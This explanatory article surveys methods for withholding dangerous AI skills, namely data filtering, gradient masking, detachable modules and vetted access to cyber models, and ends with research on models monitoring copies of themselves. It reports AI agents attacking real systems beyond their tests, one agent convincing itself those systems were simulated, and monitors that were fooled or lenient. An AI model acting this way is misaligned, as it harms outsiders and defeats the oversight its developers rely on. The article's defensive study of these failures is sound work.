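Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 otherwise. The milder method, called loss masking, leaves the medical tokens visible to the model. The stronger method uses the same mask but also replaces those tokens with a blank marker.

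The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with blank markers scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Its knowledge of biology fell slightly, and its knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

#### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report that blank markers slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold in their largest model. They define the slowdown as

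*S* = *C*(filtered) / *C*(unfiltered)

where *C*(filtered) is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and *C*(unfiltered) is the amount that an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. The filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Dropping whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

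The exact figure is uncertain. The models' computing power varied by a factor of about 100, so a model with one 7,000th of the largest one's computing power would apparently be smaller than any the researchers trained. They would have had to estimate its performance by extending a trend line.

The 7,000-fold slowdown also does not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested that by retraining the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with blank markers needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as much as the RMU model, and the one trained on filtered documents only 1.5 times as much. Thirteen times is a real improvement, but much smaller than the slowdown figure might suggest.

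Retraining larger models also took a smaller fraction of the computing power used to pretrain them. This was true after RMU and after every kind of filtering, though RMU lost its protection fastest. If the trend continues, filtering's advantage over RMU will grow with model size, but attackers will need a smaller and smaller fraction of the pretraining computing power to reverse either one.

Labeling errors also weaken filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even a small increase in the error rate had a noticeable effect. A stricter classifier can make up for this by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

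### Confining a subject to part of the network

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method called selective gradient masking that tolerates more labelling mistakes. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the subject is biology, training follows three rules:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as something else trains the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest learns to work without them.
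- Unlabelled text can change all of the weights.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. (A developer who kept them instead would have a removable module.)

The method works even on text that the classifier missed, because once the reserved weights handle most of the biology, an unlabelled biology article also tends to change them more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent as many.

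They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. To see how durable the removal was, they retrained the model until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject. They did the same for models that had been through filtering or RMU. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, which gives a useful scale for comparison:

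| Method | Biology text needed to relearn | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | about 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | about 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | about 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | about 67% |

A model that can already read English but knows no biology should need less biology text than an untrained model. A share of about two-thirds is therefore close to learning the subject from scratch, whereas RMU must have left much of the original knowledge in place.

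Selective gradient masking made training on other subjects about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient. The experiments used very small models and measured how well a model predicts text rather than whether it can do anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

### Attack skill is harder to remove

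Computer security has a distinctive vocabulary, and RMU lowered scores on the WMDP security questions almost to chance. Many of those questions cover the stages of an attack and the use of well-known hacking tools, though some are about code. A model could forget what a hacking tool does and still read code closely enough to notice that a program fails to check a password.

Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, ITPro reported. The company released the model with new safeguards that block prohibited or high-risk security requests.

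The effect of those efforts is hard to determine from the published comparisons. In a blog post, jcmunera reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, and describes the gap as intentional. But Mythos Preview was a more capable model, so it would probably have scored higher even without those efforts.

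Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, the previous Opus model, is more informative. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's published safety tests, thezvi judged Opus 4.7 more capable overall but similar in cyber ability. This would be expected if the training had held back its cyber skills while its other skills improved. It could also have happened by chance, or because the other improvements had little to do with security. Measuring the training's effect would require comparing two versions of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether Anthropic had tried to reduce their cyber skills.

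Whatever the effect was, Opus 4.7 could still attack. It attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

#### Skill that arrives without training

Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks because it had become more capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives this as the likely explanation.

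The improvement was uneven. Quartz (2026) reported results from Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which models look for flaws in software and then try to exploit them. Opus 5 found flaws 79.4 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 80 per cent, but Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

The ability to find flaws therefore seems to come with general programming skill, while exploiting them takes something more. Opus 5 may have been so far behind at exploiting flaws because it lacked cyber training. A general difference in ability seems less likely to be the reason, because Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many other tests. However, the two models could differ in other ways, and Anthropic did not compare versions of Opus 5 with and without cyber training.

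Leaving out cyber training is also a much weaker measure than filtering the pretraining text. The model can still learn about security from web text, and it can practise programming as much as any other model. A stricter developer could filter out security articles, but a great deal of ordinary programming material also teaches security, such as bug reports and discussions of why a program crashed. If the developer kept this material, the model would still learn much of the skill, but removing all of it would probably make the model worse at programming.

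The ability to manipulate other models would be harder still to filter, since it rises with general capability, as Panfilov and colleagues found.

Attack skills would also be easier to relearn than knowledge of biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues' best reason for expecting filtering to last is that good text on dangerous biology is scarce and expensive to produce. But anyone can collect plenty of text on software security, because defenders publish it to help one another. If a filtered model's weights were public, someone might soon retrain it to hack.

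### What defenders lose

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from everyone who uses the model, including people with good reasons to want it. After RMU, scores fell sharply on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, which test introductory knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues counted this as a fault. They had tried to limit such damage by writing questions mostly about offensive knowledge, and they did not apply RMU to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

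Filters also make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Supporters of removal reply that better filters can be much more selective. Rathi and Radford's token filter removed medical knowledge with little damage to biology, a closely related subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it damaged biology less than dropping whole documents did. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than the stricter of the two Wikipedia filters, yet kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the filter lost.

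Filtering pretraining data is a good answer when the dangerous knowledge is a separate subject. A hospital's assistant can do without instructions for making a virus spread more easily, and a filter might remove those while keeping what doctors need. Filtering works poorly for subjects like software flaws, where attackers and defenders need the same facts. Rathi and Radford accept that it is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they still consider it the safer choice while safeguards added after pretraining are so easy to defeat.

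Anthropic took a more selective approach with Opus 5, restricting requests instead of knowledge. Its classifiers let anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write and repair software. They block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want. These restrictions can take account of what a user is trying to do, but a jailbreak might get past them, and they offer no protection once someone has the weights.

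## Keeping attack skill in a detachable module, a separate model or vetted hands

A developer that wants to keep attack skill without giving it to everyone has three main options. It can put the skill in a part of the model that it switches off for most users, in a separate model that it never releases, or behind a check on who is asking. The first is still experimental, while OpenAI and Anthropic already use the others. An ordinary assistant loses little under any of them, but security professionals can lose a lot if they don't pass the check. The skill still exists in each case, so someone has to guard it.

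### A module that the developer can switch off

Roland and colleagues call their version of modular pretraining GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the weights in a typical layer belong to a large block known as an MLP. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The combined output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

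where *h* is the activation coming in, *E*₁ is the large shared block, *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Suppose biology is one of the sensitive subjects. When a biology text comes up in training, the following happens:

1. The model predicts the text with the shared weights and the biology module switched on. The other modules are off.
2. The training algorithm works out how the weights should change to improve the prediction.
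3. It always makes the changes to the biology module, but makes those to the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

Freezing the shared weights more often isolates biology better in the module, but the model learns the subject less well. General text always trains the shared weights. In the main experiment, training on general text also switched on a random module one time in five, so that the model would work equally well on general text whichever modules were on.

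Deleting a module sets its *m* to zero and removes its contribution. This needs no further training, so a company could offer versions with and without the subject from a single trained model. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and a developer using data filtering would have to train 16 models to get the same range.

#### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

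The first test used a small model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues scored each method by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. A score of 0.5 means the method predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. For removed topics, a lower score is better.

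| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA starts with a model trained without the four topics and adds a small adapter for each. It removed the topics best, but it scored only 0.84 on the other 44 topics, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. A little retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. The scores for removed topics are high because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary English, which every model had learned.

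The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and on about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The specialist code was in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, and stood in for a company's private software. Each module had about 49 million weights.

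GRAM and LoRA closely matched filtering's performance on both kept and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training computation that filtering needed to produce five versions of the model. All three methods also remained largely effective when Roland and colleagues retrained the models on about 500,000 tokens of a removed subject, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

Two further experiments favoured GRAM over LoRA. GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, but LoRA's adapters made one another worse. Roland and colleagues then hid half of the labels that identify each text's subject. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both LoRA and filtering, which treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text, and the relevant one apparently learned most from it, much as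 in Shilov and colleagues' experiments with selective gradient masking.

As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

#### What a module can hold

GRAM is some way from practical use. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models. Roland and colleagues don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, or whether that training would weaken the separation. They measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of what the models can do. Their retraining attack also used little text, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much to attack their own filtered models.

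Attack skill would probably be about as hard to confine to a module as it is to filter out. The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, networks, operating systems and cryptography, but the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Switching off the module would remove much of the knowledge gained from those papers but leave the programming skill that helps a model find flaws. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

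A monitor that reviews laboratory work would probably need a virology module, but a public assistant probably wouldn't, so the developer could switch the module on for the monitor alone. This safeguard would fail if the software that controls access switched the module on for the wrong user, or if someone stole the complete set of weights. A developer that publishes its weights could delete such modules first, which should be much harder to undo than refusal training.

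### An attacker that never leaves the company

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house so that hostile users can't use its attack skill. The harder it is for others to build such a model, the better this works. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo says that training one is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". GPT-Red took a huge amount of computing power to train, which supports his claim. But capable general models keep getting better at attacking without special training, so GPT-Red's lead over what criminals can already use will probably shrink.

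GPT-5.6 learned a great deal from the attacks of a separate model, GPT-Red, so keeping the attacker separate doesn't seem to weaken the defender much. But GPT-5.6 may be poorly prepared for the kinds of attack GPT-Red is bad at. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a long exchange and at hiding instructions in images, and The Next Web reports that human testers keep finding attacks it misses. A defender that wrote its own practice attacks could have the same problem. The remedy is to train against a wider range of attackers, including people.

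The drawback of this arrangement is that the attack model would be very useful to a thief. More than 90 per cent of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model, and up to 23 per cent worked against GPT-5.6. The second figure is far higher than the average of 0.05 per cent for direct injections, presumably because it counts only the strongest attacks. A thief could therefore do some harm even to GPT-5.6, which trained against GPT-Red, and probably much more to other companies' agents, which OpenAI can't repair.

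OpenAI also has to guard or delete each of GPT-Red's predecessors. It trained this series of progressively stronger attackers over six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3.

The additional burden may be modest, however, because a leading developer already has dangerous models to protect. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic had a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. A company that can't secure such a model has a serious problem whether or not it also trains a specialist attacker.

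According to ITPro, OpenAI says it protects its models with access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. The insider programme matters because an employee who works with an attacking model could misuse it without stealing it.

A model kept inside the company can also reach outsiders on its own. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Scientific American, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face said the agent took many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees later said the agents had created a message board where they left information about vulnerabilities.

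The model reached other people's systems even though it had not been released. Under OpenAI's approach, the public therefore has to trust the company's staff, its protection against theft and its ability to contain its own agents. The breach also supports the case for giving outsiders capable models, since Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the attack.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its selected users

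In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, largely because of its cyber skills. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. Anthropic offered it instead through Project Glasswing, a programme that began with about 50 organisations that maintain important software. The terms limited them to using the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to restrict access.

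An independent test gives some idea of what Anthropic was withholding. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

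Anthropic used probes on the model's internal activations to sort cyber requests into three categories. The distinction is about how often people have a good reason to ask, and how much harm could follow if they don't:

- **Prohibited use** covers requests that are very rarely benign, such as creating a computer worm.
- **High-risk dual use** covers work that defenders sometimes need but that could do significant harm in the wrong hands, such as developing exploits.
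- **Dual use** covers work that is often benign but could still do harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had vetted the partners, so it monitored their requests but did not block any based on these classifications. Its terms still banned misuse. For models on general release, it planned to block the first category and, in many or most cases, the second.

It tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, released a week or so later with an application scheme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out how the scheme later worked for those two families of models:

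| Category | Ordinary user | Verified defender |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, such as ransomware or mass theft of data | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use, such as exploiting a flaw | Blocked | Allowed |
| Ordinary dual use, such as finding a flaw | Allowed | Allowed |

Vetting the person can answer questions that a request alone leaves open, but it produces errors too. Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that its filters would sometimes block legitimate work by people it had approved.

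#### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, but that time may be short. OpenAI matched the underlying ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about three months. By July 2026, it had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it says finished the same 32-step simulation in seven of ten attempts. The public version has safeguards that Mythos Preview's partners did not face, so the release did not give attackers everything that Anthropic had withheld.

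Defenders used the time. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by the time Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. In October, when it launched a wider effort to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) said the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

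### OpenAI's two levels of access

OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak, which it reorganised into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests from the public. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, the newest of which was then GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced work, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

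| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training led it to refuse them. Blue users may gain much more on routine tasks that this test left out, such as analysing malicious software. But defenders who need to prove a flaw is exploitable get little from the lower tier.

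People without access to the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber mostly lack its willingness to do attack work. It was better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at some kinds of exploit work, but Sol did better on an open-ended search for vulnerabilities, partly because it wrote fuller reports. Sol also did better in the standard version of the hardest exploit test. The general model already had the ability, and the special training changed the model's willingness at least as much as its skill. Access therefore matters even when the less restricted model scores no higher on tests.

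### Who had access in late 2026

Anthropic split its verification scheme into three tiers in October. By then, the company's generally available models blocked "most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so more depended on passing the check. The tiers cover its Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions:

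| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

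Anthropic checks the identity of every applicant. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams must also show credentials, such as professional certificates or public evidence of their work, and carry out background checks. In-house teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier, which gives access to the most dangerous skills.

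Some limits apply to everyone, including bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients, and those clients can't send prompts themselves. Anthropic also generally requires users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

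By then, the Mythos models had reached far more people than the original partners. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra that it released on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. It rated the model's cyber capability as Critical, a level that GPT-5.6-Cyber had not reached.

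GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same setup. Approved users therefore have a much stronger tool than Sol, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra would better show how much the security training added.

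### What vetting asks people to trust

Documents from a public register are better evidence than a claim in a prompt. The group that told Claude in 2025 that it was doing defensive testing would have had a harder time passing Anthropic's current checks. A state could still pass them by setting up a front company, waiting out the required year and hiring certified testers.

Honest applicants can also fail vetting. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. A new firm can't meet those conditions, however skilled its staff. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

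Once a company passes vetting, the developer has to rely on its employees and the security of their accounts. Suppose 200 organisations each give access to 25 people, and each of those 5,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one stolen account is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of users, so wider access calls for better account security. Anthropic requires its users to replace certain access keys at least weekly, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have physical security keys. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close it.

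Vetting the user does not remove the need to trust the model. The staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute would pass any reasonable check, yet Claude models attacked outsiders during tests those staff ran. A reckless model could do the same while working on a legitimate job for a verified defender.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model of that name to stay within the limits that researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also trained it to be more cautious about what users intend. For its earlier Daybreak models, OpenAI advised customers to specify which systems a model may attack, enforce those limits through its permissions, keep it away from the open internet, and have risky actions automatically reviewed before they run. A defender that uses a model skilled at attack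 therefore still needs something to monitor what that model does.

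## Can a model monitor copies of itself?

Another copy of a capable model is often the cheapest monitor for it. Coding agents already review their own changes, and Anthropic uses Claude models to read the transcripts of other Claude models.

A model monitoring a copy of itself may judge the copy's work too leniently, miss the same problems because they share blind spots, or recognise misconduct and deliberately keep quiet. These three failures need different remedies, and researchers know much more about leniency and blind spots than about deliberate cover-up.

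### Leniency towards its own work

Language models tend to prefer their own writing when they judge text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model summarised news articles, then judged its own summaries against those of other models and people. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew roughly in line with their ability to recognise it.

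*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when capable models preferred their own answers, it was often because those answers were better. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on tasks the judging model had itself done badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more biased in favour of the ones they made. This bias is a problem for a monitor, which has to catch those mistakes.

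*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to monitoring. The researchers asked ten models to rate how safe or correct an action was, and changed only where the action appeared. Either the user presented it in a new conversation, or it was already in the conversation as something the model had done.

Models were more lenient towards actions that appeared to be their own. In a coding test, the chance that a monitor rated a random working patch above a random faulty one was 0.99 in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the monitor rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In another test, this leniency made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10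 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own.

Telling a model "you wrote this" made very little difference. The bias came from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models could therefore find no bias in testing but encounter it in actual use. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias.

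The remedy is simply to show the action to the model in a new conversation. This takes more compute, because the monitor can't reuse computation from the original session. But a separate copy should then be a better monitor than the original model asked to check its own action.

### Shared blind spots

Giving the copy a new conversation does not help if it would make the same mistake from scratch. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10 per cent get past both and the second monitor adds nothing.

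Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of how far two models' errors overlap:

*k* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

Here *c*(observed) is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*(expected) is the share that independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Two independent monitors that each catch 90 per cent of attacks agree 82 per cent of the time, because both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent. If each monitor misses a share *q* of attacks, both miss *q*² + *kq*(1 − *q*):

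| How often the monitors agree | *k* | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0 | 1% |
| 91% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

More than five times as many attacks get through at 91 per cent agreement as at 82 per cent.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They then had nine models mark the exam answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was fair, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67 per cent correct.

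Using a different model is therefore not enough to make the judge independent. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Later research found similar overlap in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance, especially if they came from the same developer or were both highly accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

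Voting doesn't necessarily fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

#### Does a different model make a better second monitor?

Exams and forecasts are only indirect evidence about monitoring. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open models as monitors that look for hidden backdoors in short programs. The models came from nine lineages, or groups with a common pretraining origin. Better monitors agreed with one another more, mostly because they caught the same backdoors. Agreement due to shared errors did not grow with skill, which is more reassuring than Goel and colleagues' result.

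However, a monitor paired with an equally skilled one from another lineage detected no more than it did with one from its own. The advantage of a panel over its best member also shrank as the members improved, and none of the methods that chose panels for diversity beat the best single monitor on new data.

On this evidence, a developer should not replace a strong monitor with a weaker one just because the weaker one comes from elsewhere. But Jha's monitors had at most 32 billion weights. And because other models wrote the backdoors, the experiment did not test the main worry about self-monitoring, which is that a model may be especially likely to miss a backdoor written by its own copy.

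Copies of one model can also differ usefully if they get different instructions or further training. Jha describes an earlier experiment in which Koran and colleagues tested 12 monitors built from GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly 95 per cent of the varied five-monitor panels beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost.

### What the monitor gets to read

In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Anthropic's September assessment of these incidents contains evidence for and against using Claude to monitor Claude. Anthropic ran the transcripts of the three main incidents through monitors that were not in use during the tests. Its offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, is Claude Opus 4.8 with special instructions, followed by a second filter. The auto-mode classifier, from Claude Code, checks each action before it runs.

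| Model in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% with the model's reasoning, about 50% without | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Some, but only because the model stated the harm in its reasoning | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the worst incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and results, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

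Removing the reasoning does not always work, though. The internal research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either run, but this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

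The evidence from fresh copies of the attacking models is more hopeful. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result separately recognised real systems far more often than the original had. Copies of the internal research model did too. They judged that 66 per cent of the evidence the original had gathered about its surroundings pointed to the real internet, whereas the original had judged that only 31 per cent did.

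These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real but counted only what the originals had volunteered. Even so, a copy that had not spent hours on the task could recognize what the original had explained away.

A monitor still needs some context. A single result can reveal that a system belongs to a real company, but not whether the company has agreed to a test. Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, possibly because its instructions told it not to block the intended parts of a capture-the-flag exercise. In August, Anthropic advised its testing partners to give monitors the scope of the exercise, including the permitted targets and actions. A good monitor would have the rules and the raw evidence, and would check the agent's explanation rather than assume it is true.

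#### Separate evidence for separate monitors

Whether an attack misleads a monitor can depend more on the records the monitor reads than on its underlying model. Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* with 12 small monitors that approve or block company payments. The monitors covered every combination of four model families and three independent records. In the main test, each attack that got a fraudulent payment approved misled monitors from all four model families, but only those that read the affected record.

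Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two different records blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4 per cent and was no safer. Three copies of one model, each reading a different record, could therefore be a better check against fraud than three different models all reading the same record.

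The choice of model mattered more for the opposite error, blocking correct payments. Instructions planted in the material caused small models to make this error, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored them in all but one case. No rule based on the 12 small monitors alone could withstand every attack. Adding an ordinary program that compares the fields of a payment, and is unaffected by planted instructions, made it possible to withstand all the attacks tested.

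A payment is easy to check because a company keeps several records of what it owes. There may be no such record for checking an agent's claim that its surroundings are simulated, unless the developer provides one, such as a log of which systems belong to the exercise.

#### Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts

Copies of a model can read far more than people can. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent a minute on each of the 9.2 million and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years.

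The review again found the four known incidents, including the one that the offline monitor would have missed. This is a fairly small test of reliability, since a reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. Claude also never saw the transcripts that the first scan had passed over. Anthropic's original search in July relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

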